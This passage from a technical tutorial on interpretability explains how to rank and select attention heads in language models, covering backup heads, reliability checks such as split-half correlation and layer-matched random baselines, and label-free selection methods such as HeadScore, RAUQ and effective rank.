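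*Conditional Co-Ablation* starts from a group of heads that the user already considers important. It measures the effect of ablating every other head with the group present, removes the group, and measures again. The score is the growth in effect:

$$C_h = \mathcal{E}(h \mid \text{group removed}) - \mathcal{E}(h \mid \text{group present})$$

$\mathcal{E}$ measures how much the model's output distribution changes, so the method needs no labels. It takes about twice as many runs as a full sweep. The paper proves that scores from the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head, because the two can have the same output, gradient and ablation effect.

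With the three name movers as the group, a known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. This result depends on the choice of group, since other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 40%, which is no better than chance. Outside this well-studied case, the method's scores agreed with separately measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

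Some effects can appear only when more than two heads are removed together. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports 50 sets of two or more heads that produce a target impairment when removed together, although no head in them does so alone. Nearly every head in these sets is necessary for the impairment, mostly because the search had already discarded unnecessary heads.

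Testing a few groups of heads is not enough to show that a selection is complete. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their 26-head circuit and from the full model, then compared the remaining score gaps. The gaps were similar when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But a greedy search found subsets whose removal made the circuit's gap and the model's differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original gap.

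Some behaviours lack a strong backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use for the concept of animacy and searched again with the same method. It found no compact replacement in any of the models, though the search could have missed a more widely distributed one.

Testing all pairs of heads in a large model is impractical, but a shortlist of 30 heads has only 435 pairs. The shortlist should include heads with a large direct effect and a small total effect, because the model is most likely to have compensated for their removal. It should also include heads whose scores grow after the leading group is removed, because a backup head may have no direct effect in the intact model.

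## Checking that a head ranking is reliable

Sorting 1,024 heads by score always puts some at the top, even when the scores are pure noise. Before using a ranking, a researcher should check whether new data would give the same top heads and whether those heads matter more than others. The checks below start with the one that takes the least compute.

### Two measures of agreement

Spearman correlation compares two complete rankings. If $d_h$ is the difference between the two ranks of head $h$, and $N$ heads have no ties, then

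$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_h d_h^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

Rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Top-$k$ overlap counts how many heads are among the first $k$ in both rankings. Some papers instead use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared heads by the number that appear in either top-$k$ set.

Suppose a researcher ranks six heads on half of the data. The table shows two possible results from the other half.

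| Head | First half | Other half, case 1 | Other half, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| F | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Spearman correlation | | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Top-2 overlap | | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Case 2 has the higher correlation, even though the best head from the first half has dropped to third. The overlap is therefore the better measure for someone who needs only a few heads. Two unrelated rankings of $N$ heads have on average $k^2/N$ heads in common among their top $k$, which is one head for the top 40 of 1,600.

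### Split the data in half

One way to check a head ranking is to divide the examples at random into two halves, score every head on each half and compare the results. This needs many random splits, because the results from a single split can agree by chance. Examples that belong together, such as two texts about the same patient, should stay in the same half.

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) did this for Qwen3-14B on the task of assigning diagnosis codes, such as N18.9, to hospital discharge summaries. One prompt listed all 5,651 codes, and the other listed a shortlist of about 1,550. The model writes a code one character at a time. Saha Roy scored all 1,600 heads by how much ablating each one weakens the model's preference for the chosen character, using gradient estimates where there was no direct measurement. The table shows medians over 200 random splits of 94 patients.

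| Decision | Codes in the prompt | Spearman correlation | Top-8 overlap | Top-40 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | All | 0.90 | 7 | 38 |
| Later characters | All | 0.94 | 8 | 37 |
| Character that differs from a similar code named earlier | All | 0.82 | 8 | 35 |
| First letter | Shortlist | 0.81 | 8 | 37 |
| Later characters | Shortlist | 0.79 | 8 | 38 |
| Character that differs from a similar code named earlier | Shortlist | 0.63 | 8 | 36 |

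The top eight heads were the same even where the correlation was only 0.63. Most heads have effects close to zero, so noise determines their order and lowers the correlation without changing the top of the list.

Other effects are harder to measure. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) removed only the component of a head's output that points along the current token's own value vector. With 64 documents in each half, the effects on the loss had a split-half correlation of 0.80 in GPT-2, 0.53 in Pythia-410M and 0.42 in Pythia-160M. They call effects reliable at a correlation of 0.6 or higher and unresolvable below 0.3. These limits are rules of thumb, but a ranking with a correlation of 0.42 clearly needs more data.

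Half the data gives noisier scores than all of it. The Spearman–Brown formula, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies to measurements of how irrelevant text changes a model's answers, estimates the reliability of the full sample from the split-half correlation $r$:

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

The correction formula raises 0.42 to 0.59. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) cautions that the formula is only approximate for rank correlations. Basavaraj and Kumar don't use it, so their limits apply to the uncorrected values.

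### Draw a fresh sample

The two halves share whatever is unusual about the original sample, so the next check is to collect new examples and repeat the whole procedure, including any filtering and the choice of $k$.

For long-context retrieval, a few examples may be enough to rank heads reliably. *HydraHead* compared rankings of the heads in Qwen3-1.7B with a ranking based on 32 examples. The correlation was about 0.92 with six examples and levelled off by twelve. This is an easier test than comparing two separate sets of six, because the ranking from 32 examples is less noisy, and it is easier still if the 32 include the six. The prompts are also very uniform, since they all ask for a fact hidden in a long text.

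The clinical results show that a head ranking based on a small sample can be unreliable. Saha Roy also ranked the heads separately for each discharge summary and tested the top eight by copying their outputs into a run on another patient's summary. For first letters, with about 19 decisions per summary, the top eight from a single summary restored 45% of the original preference, compared with 67% for the top eight from all summaries combined. For later characters, with about 70 decisions per summary, the single-summary heads did better, restoring 59% compared with 48%.

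How many examples a ranking needs depends mostly on the gap at the cut-off. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, prove a bound for scores that are averages over independent pairs of prompts. Rearranged, it guarantees the correct top $m$ of $N$ heads with probability $1-\delta$ if the number of pairs satisfies

$$n > 8\left(\frac{\nu}{g}\right)^2 \ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

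Here $g$ is the true gap between the scores of the heads ranked $m$ and $m+1$, and $\nu$ measures how much a head's score varies between pairs, similar to a standard deviation. With 1,024 heads and a probability of 95%, 85 pairs are enough if the gap equals $\nu$, but a gap a tenth as large requires about 8,500. This is a worst-case guarantee, so smaller samples often work, but it is still a good reason to put the cut-off at a large gap rather than at a round number.

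Repeating a head selection with new random seeds shows whether it holds for new prompts only if the seeds change the prompts. Li, Khargonekar and Shen selected heads that respond to the counts of two symbols in a prompt. For three of their four symbol orders, the prompts were the same for every seed, so all five seeds gave the same heads. They note that this agreement is not evidence about new prompts. When the order was random, the two least similar of three selections had a Jaccard index of 5/9, equivalent to two sets of seven heads sharing five.

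### Try another dataset for the same task

A ranking can be stable within one dataset and still depend on its format. Low agreement between two datasets can also be due to noise, because noise in either ranking lowers their correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reliabilities of the two rankings. Saha Roy's first-letter rankings illustrate this. After the Spearman–Brown correction, their reliabilities are about 0.95 with all codes in the prompt and 0.90 with the shortlist, so noise alone would leave a correlation of about 0.92. The observed correlation was 0.55, so shortening the list really did change the ranking. The two top-40 sets still shared 31 heads, but the highest-ranked head for the full list fell out of the top eight for the shortlist.

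Heads selected for one version of a task may not work as well on a slightly different version. Li, Khargonekar and Shen took eight heads selected for one order of the symbols and tested them on the other orders. The scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, where 1 means that patching these heads fully reproduces the effect of changing the counts and 0 means that it is no better than not patching.

*HydraHead* used five versions of its retrieval test. The versions that hide numbers agreed most closely on which heads to select, while those that hide long random identifiers selected different ones, so the researchers combined the heads from all five. Users who don't know which format they will face can do the same.

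### Compare with random heads from the same layers

Removing the same number of random heads shows how much damage any removal of that size does. The random heads should come from the same layers as the selected ones, because the effect of changing a head depends strongly on its depth. *HydraHead*, for example, keeps full attention in a quarter of the heads, converts the rest to linear attention, which needs less computation, and trains the model further. The table shows the accuracy of retrieving a single fact.

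| Heads that keep full attention | 16,000–32,000 tokens | 64,000–256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from the whole model | 59.4% | 33.0% |
| Random, the same number in each layer | 87.1% | 65.3% |
| Highest scores, the same number in each layer | 91.1% | 65.2% |
| Highest scores, from the whole model | 98.7% | 81.7% |

The highest-scoring heads look 39 points better than random heads from the whole model at the shorter lengths. When both sets have the same number of heads in each layer, the advantage is 4 points at the shorter lengths and disappears at the longer ones. Choosing the highest scores from the whole model worked best, but to measure how much of that gain comes from the particular heads, we would need to compare them with a random set that has the same uneven distribution over layers.

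Comparing the selected heads with one random set is not enough, because results can vary widely between random sets. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) tested DiffHeads, a method that looks for the heads behind social bias. DiffHeads asks a model questions such as which of two groups is more trustworthy, and counts an answer as unfair if it picks a group and as fair if it declines. Before any heads were removed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave unfair answers 76% of the time. Alam then removed ten random sets of ten heads, one set at a time, matched by layer to the selected heads. One set left most answers unclassifiable, and the other nine gave rates from 64% to 100%, so a single random set could have shown the rate either falling or rising.

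Alam recommends at least ten matched random sets. The probability that the selected heads do more damage than all $R$ random sets by chance is $1/(R+1)$. Ten sets can therefore give a p-value no lower than about 9%, and reaching 5% takes 19 sets.

### Test the heads on data not used for selection

A noisy ranking places some heads near the top only because of measurement error. If 1,024 heads all have no effect and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 point, the largest measured effect will be about 3.2 points on average. On new data, that head's measured effect will average zero. This problem is especially likely when heads are selected using only a handful of labelled examples.

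For this reason, the fixed-attention experiments in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* scored heads on one set of texts and reported results on another. The clinical study ranked heads separately on two halves of the patients, by their importance for the character that separates similar codes. When measured on the other half, the top eight heads from one half had at least 83% of the total importance of that other half's own top eight.

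Li, Khargonekar and Shen ran a more demanding test, selecting eight heads using only strings of symbols and then removing them while the model worked with sentences. The model read sixteen short reports, such as "the item is open", and judged whether one state had more support than the other. Removing the selected heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, while removing random sets of eight heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8. The selected heads evidently do more than process the kind of prompt used to find them.

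### Stable but wrong

A ranking can pass the split-half test and still measure something other than head importance. Basavaraj and Kumar also scored each head by the cosine between its output and the current token's value vector. This score had a split-half correlation above 0.99 in all three models. But its correlation with the effect of removing the output's component along that vector was 0.46 in GPT-2, 0.15 in Pythia-160M and −0.03 in Pythia-410M. Correcting for noise raises the Pythia-160M correlation only to 0.23.

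The bias heads are a more serious case. Their ranking had a corrected split-half reliability of 0.95 in Qwen and 0.96 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reliability fell to about zero when Alam shuffled the fairness labels. DiffHeads compares answers from two prompts, one for a direct answer and one for step-by-step reasoning. In Qwen, 48 of the 57 unfair answers came from the direct prompt and 31 of the 43 fair ones from the reasoning prompt. A head that responds to the prompt's wording would therefore get a high score in both halves of the data.

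Alam first suspected answer length, because a ranking based on length alone had a correlation of −0.95 with the fairness ranking in Qwen. To test this, Alam kept the ten selected heads and asked the same questions with two more prompts, one for a detailed answer and one for a single sentence. Among the one-sentence answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the heads' score, which rules it out as the explanation. Across all four prompts, the choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation.

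Fixing the prompt doesn't settle what the score measures, either. In 59 of the 60 one-sentence answers, the unfair label coincided with naming a social group, so we can't tell from these data whether the score reflects bias or just the mention of a group.

Removing the selected heads didn't make either model fairer on new questions. One version of the selection seemed to reduce unfair answers in Llama by 12.7 points, but 31% of the answers couldn't be classified. The test could detect an effect, since removing the heads selected for fair answers turned 8 of Qwen's refusals and 13 of Llama's into unfair answers, with no changes the other way. The results show that this procedure hasn't located bias in heads, but they don't rule out that it can be located there, because Alam used 60 questions to select heads, compared with 2,516 in the original work.

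Scoring heads on text that involves no decision can expose some of these problems. Saha Roy applied the clinical procedure to ordinary prose, treating a random letter as the choice, and found 309 heads with a significant positive effect and 282 with a significant negative effect, because some heads shift the scores of letters everywhere. Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's effect in prose from its effect at real decisions. Subtracting the effects in one half of the prose positions from those in the other half left no significant heads.

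A coding error can produce the same wrong ranking on every run, so repeatability doesn't rule one out. To check for such errors, Basavaraj and Kumar rebuilt the head outputs from the attention weights and value vectors, then compared them with what the model passes to the output matrix. The relative error was 0.0002 with correct code and at least about 1.4 when they deliberately scrambled the heads.

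### Choices that change the list

DiffHeads scores a head by how strongly its contribution points in a reference direction, but its description doesn't specify which layer that direction comes from. Alam tried both the final layer and the head's own layer. In Qwen, the corrected split-half reliability was 0.91 with the final layer and 0.95 with the head's own layer, yet the two selections shared only 2 of 10 heads.

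Alam's own records had a similar problem. Rebuilding the stored Qwen selection from the paper's description recovered 3 of its 10 heads, because the stored version had used the other reference direction. Switching to that direction recovered 7, and only the saved average scores reproduced all 10. So it is worth asking a colleague to rebuild the selection from the written description alone.

### What a report of head importance should state

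- The exact model, its numerical precision, the prompts and the number of independent examples.
- The scored tokens, the performance measure, the replacement for the head's output, and any reference direction or scaling within layers.
- The number of selected heads, the rule for choosing that number, and every use of labels along the way.
- The split-half correlation and top-k overlap, the number of splits, and whether the figures include the Spearman–Brown correction.
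- The agreement with a fresh sample and with a second dataset, next to the highest agreement that noise would allow.
- The results of every random set matched by layer, since an average hides the spread.
- The effect on held-out data, including the number of unusable answers and how the evaluation counted them.
- The most plausible alternative explanation for the scores, and the experiment that tested it.
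- The full list of heads with their scores for each example. Alam saved these, and could run every later reliability check without using the model again.

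## Choosing heads without labels

Without labels, a researcher can still observe where a head attends, inspect its weights and measure how the output changes when the head is removed. Label-free methods rank heads from these observations by assuming that useful heads have a recognisable property. The ranking is reliable only to the extent that this assumption holds. These methods also often use labels at another step, such as tuning a setting on a benchmark.

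### Heads whose attention forms a tree

An early test case was constituency parsing, which divides a sentence into a tree of nested phrases, such as "the old dog" in "the old dog slept". Researchers had already built these trees from attention weights, but they used hand-annotated trees to find the right heads. In *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2020) avoided annotations by assuming that a head tracks syntax if its attention divides sentences neatly into nested groups.

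1. For one head, measure how much the attention weights of every two words in a sentence differ.
2. Find the tree with the lowest cost. A phrase is cheap if its words have similar attention weights and its two halves have different ones.
3. Do this for all heads on unannotated sentences, and rank the heads from the lowest cost to the highest.
4. Build a tree from each of the top heads and merge the trees.

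The cost of a phrase from word $i$ to word $j$ in a sentence of $n$ words is

$$C(i,j) = \frac{j-i+1}{n}\Big[D_{\text{in}}(i,j) + \min_{k}\big(C(i,k) + C(k+1,j) - D_{\text{cross}}(i,k,j)\big)\Big]$$

where $D_{\text{in}}$ is the average difference within the phrase, $D_{\text{cross}}$ is the average difference between its two halves, and a single word costs 0. The fraction in front gives longer phrases more weight.

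Suppose a sentence has three words, and their attention weights differ by 0.1 between words 1 and 2, 0.8 between words 1 and 3, and 0.7 between words 2 and 3. Grouping the first two words gives a cost of 0.53 − 0.75 = −0.22. The cost is 0 for a head that gives every word the same attention weights and for a head where all three differences are 1, so the head that forms groups ranks first. Without $D_{\text{cross}}$, the lowest possible cost would be 0, and a head that sends all its attention to one sink token would reach it.

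The table shows how closely the resulting trees match human annotations, as an F1 score from 0 to 100. The middle column is the average for six versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, in which words can attend in both directions.

| How the heads were chosen | Six models | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single head or layer, using annotated trees | 39.8 | 34.5 |
| Best 20 heads, using annotated trees | 44.7 | 38.5 |
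| Top 30 without labels, older cost formula | 31.6 | 21.9 |
| Top 30 without labels, new formula | 37.9 | 26.1 |
| New formula, cut-off where the cost rises fastest | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| All heads | 38.0 | 26.1 |

The new formula clearly improves on the old one, but using every head works about as well as using the top 30. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from merging many trees, and the ranking adds less than two points. A rule that ignores the model and always splits off the first word reaches 39.4, but its trees differ from those built from attention. The attention trees from the smaller XLNet model contain 58% of the noun phrases, compared with 24% for the rule, but only 31% of the verb phrases, compared with 71% for the rule.

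Li, Kim and colleagues attribute the poor results for GPT-2 to its restriction that a word can attend only to itself and earlier words. Most large language models share this restriction, so the results matter more today. Heads chosen using annotated trees were still useful in GPT-2, so the information was present, but the label-free score failed to identify the heads that contained it.

The method did not depend on annotated trees, but the researchers looked at score curves and attention maps before deciding to search for the cut-off only beyond the first 30 heads. Such choices are common. *Unsupervised and Few-shot Parsing from Pretrained Language Models* (Zeng and Xiong, 2022) cites a finding that most unsupervised parsers rely heavily on settings tuned on a validation set.

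### The same idea for conversations

Li, Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues*, looked for heads that link each utterance to the earlier one it responds to. They average a head's attention weights over the tokens of each pair of utterances, giving a weight $A_{ij}$, and find the tree $T$ with the largest total weight. For a dialogue with $n$ utterances, the support score is the average weight of the links in that tree:

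$$S_{\text{tree}}(h) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{(i,j)\in T} A_{ij}$$

The researchers assumed that a head with strong weights along a tree captures the real structure of the conversation. They tested the 192 encoder heads of BART, a model that takes in one text and generates another, on chats between players of a board game. They also fine-tuned BART to put shuffled utterances back in order, which requires no annotation.

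| Head used | BART | BART trained on reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Highest support over all dialogues | 56.6 | 56.7 |
| Highest support in each dialogue | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Best head in hindsight | 57.6 | 59.5 |
| No head: link each utterance to the previous one | 56.8 | 56.8 |

The heads with the highest overall support were among the best 10% but were never the best, and choosing by support barely improved on linking neighbouring utterances. This is probably because a head can have strong support for the wrong tree. If a head always puts 90% of its attention on the previous utterance, its support is 0.9, but its tree just links each utterance to the previous one, as in the last row.

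### Matching a question with its answer options

Parsing needs many links per sentence, while a multiple-choice question needs only one choice. The query-key score that Tulchinskii and colleagues use to read a single head's choice is a dot product for each option $i$:

$$s_h(i) = q_N^\top k_{t_i}$$

Here $N$ is the last token of the prompt and $t_i$ is the line break after option $i$, by which point the model has read the whole option. The option with the highest score is the head's answer. The score uses queries and keys from before the model rotates them by position, so it doesn't depend on how far an option is from the end of the prompt.

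Scoring options this way needs no labels, but the main results use heads chosen with labels, on the 5% of questions set aside for this. The largest gain was 49.8 points on HaluDialogue, where Llama-3.1-70B got only 18.9% of questions right and its best head got 68.7%. For the instruction-tuned version, the gain was 15.9 points. On MMLU, the best head of Llama-3-70B did slightly worse than the model itself.

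The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with no worked examples in the prompt. CosmosQA tests reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether the model can pick the most plausible continuation of a scene.

| Source of the answer | MMLU | CosmosQA | HellaSwag | HaluDialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | 59.0% | 80.6% | 38.8% | 51.2% |
| Output corrected for favoured letters | 62.4% | 84.7% | 63.0% | 58.3% |
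| One head, chosen with labels | 63.4% | 84.0% | 63.4% | 57.0% |
| Heads chosen on synthetic questions | 61.7% | 83.1% | 49.1% | 51.3% |

The second row uses PriDe, an existing method that reorders the options to estimate how strongly a model prefers certain letters, then removes that preference. In this model, it did about as well as the head, so much of the gain on HellaSwag may come from avoiding a bias towards certain letters. But PriDe is less dependable. In Llama-2-7B, it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag from 26.5% to 17.8%, while the best head reached 33.0%.

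Worked examples in the prompt also reduce the gap between the head and the model's output. With five examples, Llama-3.1-8B's output was right 63.6% of the time on HellaSwag, and the head was right 64.9% of the time. The head is therefore most useful when a model has the information but does not output it in the required format.

### HeadScore

To choose a head without answers, Tulchinskii and colleagues assume that a useful head attends to the options and does not always pick the same letter. On a set $D$ of unlabelled questions, they compute

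$$\text{HeadScore}(h) = \left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{i} a^h_{N t_i}\right)\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_i a^h_{N t_i} \neq \hat\imath_h\Big]\right)$$

The left bracket is the average attention from the last token to the ends of the options. The right bracket is the share of questions on which the head's choice differs from $\hat\imath_h$, the option it picks most often.

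The invented heads below show what the formula can and can't detect. As in the researchers' data, each question has six options, and the correct answer is A, B, C or D equally often. The last two options, "I don't know" and "None of the above", are never correct.

| Behaviour of the head | Attention on the options | Share of choices that differ from the favourite | HeadScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the correct option | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
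| Always picks a wrong option, using A to D equally often | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Picks at random among all six | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Always picks the last option | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

HeadScore eliminates the head that always picks the same position, which would rank first by attention alone. But it doesn't distinguish heads that choose correctly from heads that choose wrongly, and it scores heads that choose at random slightly higher than both. A user could detect a random head without labels by shuffling the options and checking whether the head still picks the same text, but a consistently wrong head would also pass this test.

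Tulchinskii and colleagues claim in their abstract that this score recovers the best heads in every model, but their claims in the body of the paper are more cautious. In Llama-3.1-8B, head 19 of layer 16 scores near the top and is accurate on all four datasets, but some other high-scoring heads perform poorly. In each of the three models they discuss in detail, the head with the highest HeadScore on real questions was consistently accurate, and many other good heads also ranked high.

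These results support using HeadScore to make a shortlist of heads. They are weaker evidence for relying on its top-ranked head in a new model. The gains of up to 49.8 points come from heads chosen with labels, so they don't measure how well HeadScore works.

### Synthetic questions

A program can also generate questions with known answers. Tulchinskii and colleagues generated 2,500 questions of the form 'Which of the following options corresponds to "optimal"?', with "optimal" itself among the options. They kept the 5% of heads that answered these best and averaged their query-key scores on real questions. This assumes that heads which match identical words will also match a real question with its answer.

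As the earlier table shows, this works well on MMLU and CosmosQA, where the synthetic heads come within 2 points of the head chosen with labels. On HellaSwag, they score 14 points below it, and on HaluDialogue they do no better than the model's own output. The paper suggests that handling long options, reasoning more deeply and following a conversation require skills that the synthetic task doesn't test.

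The synthetic task is also too easy to distinguish between the best heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of the top 20 heads scored at least 99.5% on the English questions, so their order is close to arbitrary. Harder synthetic questions that resemble the real task would probably give a more useful ranking.

Another option is to reuse a head that someone else found with labels. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads chosen on prompts without instructions worked just as well for MMLU when instructions were added. But on HellaSwag, the reused head scored 58.4%, compared with 67.9% for heads chosen again for each prompt.

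### Attention to the previous token

Open-ended answers have no options to compare. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) looks for heads that reveal when a model is making something up. When asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, Llama-3.1-8B wrote "falcon" instead of gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 usually attended strongly to the previous token, but did so much less at "falcon".

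The difference between right and wrong answers was clear in the head with the most attention to the previous token, while averaging over all heads in the layer largely hid it. The method, called RAUQ, therefore assumes that this head is the informative one in each layer. For an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$, it works as follows:

1. In each layer $l$ from the middle third of the model, choose the head

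$$h_l = \arg\max_h \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N} a^{l,h}_{i,i-1}$$

2. Set the confidence in the first token to its probability, $c_1 = P(y_1)$, and update it at every later token:

$$c_i = \alpha\, P(y_i) + (1-\alpha)\, a^{l,h_l}_{i,i-1}\, c_{i-1}$$

3. Compute the layer's uncertainty, $u_l = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln c_i$, and take the highest value over the layers.

For ordinary pretrained models, $\alpha$ is 0.2. Suppose the model gives its three answer tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The chosen head puts 0.7 of its attention on the previous token at the second token but only 0.1 at the third.

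| Token | Probability | Attention to the previous token | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | – | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.66 = 0.23 |

The uncertainty is 0.66. If the attention had stayed at 0.7, the last confidence would have been 0.55 and the uncertainty 0.37. The token probabilities are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the attention. Because each confidence depends on the one before, low confidence in one token also lowers the confidence in the tokens after it.

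The rule chooses heads separately for each answer but usually picks the same ones. Vazhentsev and colleagues examined its choices in 13 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and in 11 of them it chose the same head most often for both translation and questions in conversations. The method therefore relies mostly on a fixed set of heads of the kind Voita and colleagues called positional.

### Comparison with heads chosen on validation data

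Vazhentsev and colleagues also used 100 validation examples per task to choose one head per layer, and kept those heads fixed. They compared the two versions by how much the average quality of the answers improves when a user discards the most uncertain ones, up to half. A score of 0 is no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 is the best possible.

Over 12 datasets, the label-free choice averaged 0.395 and the validated heads 0.394. Each version was ahead on six datasets, and they never differed by more than 0.015. Elsewhere the paper reports 0.413 for the label-free version on the same model and datasets, so a gap of 0.001 is too small to tell which is better. The close scores are still good evidence that the validation data added little.

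This agreement could mean that the rule finds the best heads, or that the exact choice matters little once the score includes token probabilities. Attention itself does contribute, since removing it from the update lowered the average from 0.413 to 0.330. In a simpler method that uses only attention, adding the head selection raised the average from 0.101 to 0.144 but lowered the result for conversation summaries from 0.117 to −0.043.

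RAUQ does only modestly better than measures that use no heads. Across four models, it ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one about 71.6% of the time, compared with 71.0% for perplexity. The version for instruction-tuned models sets $\alpha$ to 0.9 and replaces the token probability with an entropy-based measure. It averaged 0.379, compared with 0.365 for token entropy alone. RAUQ's main practical advantage is speed. It adds about 0.3% to the running time, while methods that sample several answers add more than 400%.

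RAUQ is not completely free of labels either. Its value of $\alpha$ for pretrained models comes from tuning on a small set of examples from other tasks, which required some measure of answer quality. RAUQ uses the same value for every pretrained model and dataset, so a new user doesn't have to repeat the tuning.

Detectors trained on labelled answers did better than RAUQ when the test came from the same task. Across ten datasets, the best detector averaged 0.538, compared with 0.432 for RAUQ. When the detectors had not been trained on the test task, RAUQ did much better on average.

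### Entropy rules

A user can also select heads by the entropy of their attention weights, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested as a sign of inactivity. Four equal weights give an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. This requires only unlabelled text, but the user has to decide in advance whether focused or spread-out heads are more useful for the task.

Loveland, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning*, use an entropy rule to select heads in a language model applied to networks of texts, such as papers linked by citations. The model reads the network as one long text, so linked texts can end up far apart. The method increases the attention between linked texts in the selected heads. It selects these heads once, before use, with the entropy rule if there are no labels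 and with a gradient score if there are. The full method improved classification by up to 5.0% on real networks, but this figure doesn't show how much the choice of heads contributed.

Entropy doesn't depend on which token receives the attention. A head that puts 97% of its weight on a relevant document and a head that puts 97% on an attention sink can have the same entropy. Sinks are so common in large models that a rule favouring low entropy will select many heads that attend to them unless it ignores attention to the first token.

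Preferring heads with high entropy can also fail. When Li, Kim and colleagues scored heads by all possible trees instead of only the best one, heads that attend broadly ranked above the more focused heads that track syntax.

### Selection from the weights alone

Yang and colleagues use entropy to measure how far a few directions dominate a head's product $W_K^\top W_Q$, which is their sign that the head searches the whole text. The singular values $\sigma_k$ of this product measure the strength of each direction. After dividing them by their sum to get $\hat\sigma_k$, the researchers compute the effective rank:

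$$R_h = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \hat\sigma_k \ln \hat\sigma_k\Big)$$

Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4, while four directions with shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.18. The full product has millions of entries, but in typical models its singular values can be computed from a 128 × 128 matrix. In every layer, the half of the key-value groups with the lowest average effective rank keep full attention, and the rest attend only to the first and the most recent tokens.

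The table shows average scores on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts. DuoAttention, an earlier method, trains a gate to identify the heads that need full attention.

| Heads that keep full attention | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39.1 | 48.7 |
| Half, lowest effective rank | 38.8 | 47.6 |
| Half, DuoAttention | 36.7 | 45.8 |
| Half, random | 29.5 | 30.9 |
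| Half, highest effective rank | 21.5 | 23.3 |

The ranking contains information about which heads need distant tokens, since reversing it does much more damage than choosing heads at random. The ranking also beat the trained gate, although it never uses any text.

It is less clear why it works. Stable rank, another common measure of how far a few directions dominate, scored only 32.5 in the Llama model, hardly better than random selection. Ranking heads by the overall size of the product scored 40.1. The results therefore depend heavily on the exact formula, and theory alone would not have identified the best one.

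Using weights alone also gives the same ranking of heads for every task. That works for deciding which heads need a full cache, because Yang and colleagues found that the typical distance over which a head attends changes little with the length of the text. It doesn't help with finding the heads for a particular skill, and Elhelo and Geva's method is a better fit for that.

### Influence on the model's own output

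A user can also rank heads by how much their removal changes the model's predictions on unlabelled inputs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence as Li and Janson did:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\, P_{\setminus h}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Like the ranking in Greedy-Gnorm, this score assumes that heads with a large effect on the output are the useful ones.

Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each. Removing head A lowers the probability of "yes" to 30%, and removing head B raises it to 70%. Both heads get a score of 0.087. If the correct answer is "yes", A helps and B hurts, and if it is "no", the reverse is true. We can't tell which head to keep from the inputs and the model alone.

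Ranking heads by influence is often acceptable for pruning, because the aim is to make the smaller model behave like the original. It is less suitable for finding heads that are more accurate than the model's output. On HellaSwag, Llama-3.1-8B's output was wrong on 61% of the questions, so the ranking could favour heads that produce those errors. The head that was almost 25 points more accurate than the output was valuable because its choices often differed from the model's.

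## Choosing a layer without labels

Many applications use the residual stream after a whole layer instead of the outputs of single heads. Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 layers to choose from, compared with 1,024 heads. A researcher with labels can train a probe at every layer and keep the layer whose probe performs best. Without labels, the researcher can use a fixed layer or choose one with a rule based on the geometry of the vectors.

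### The last layer and the middle layer

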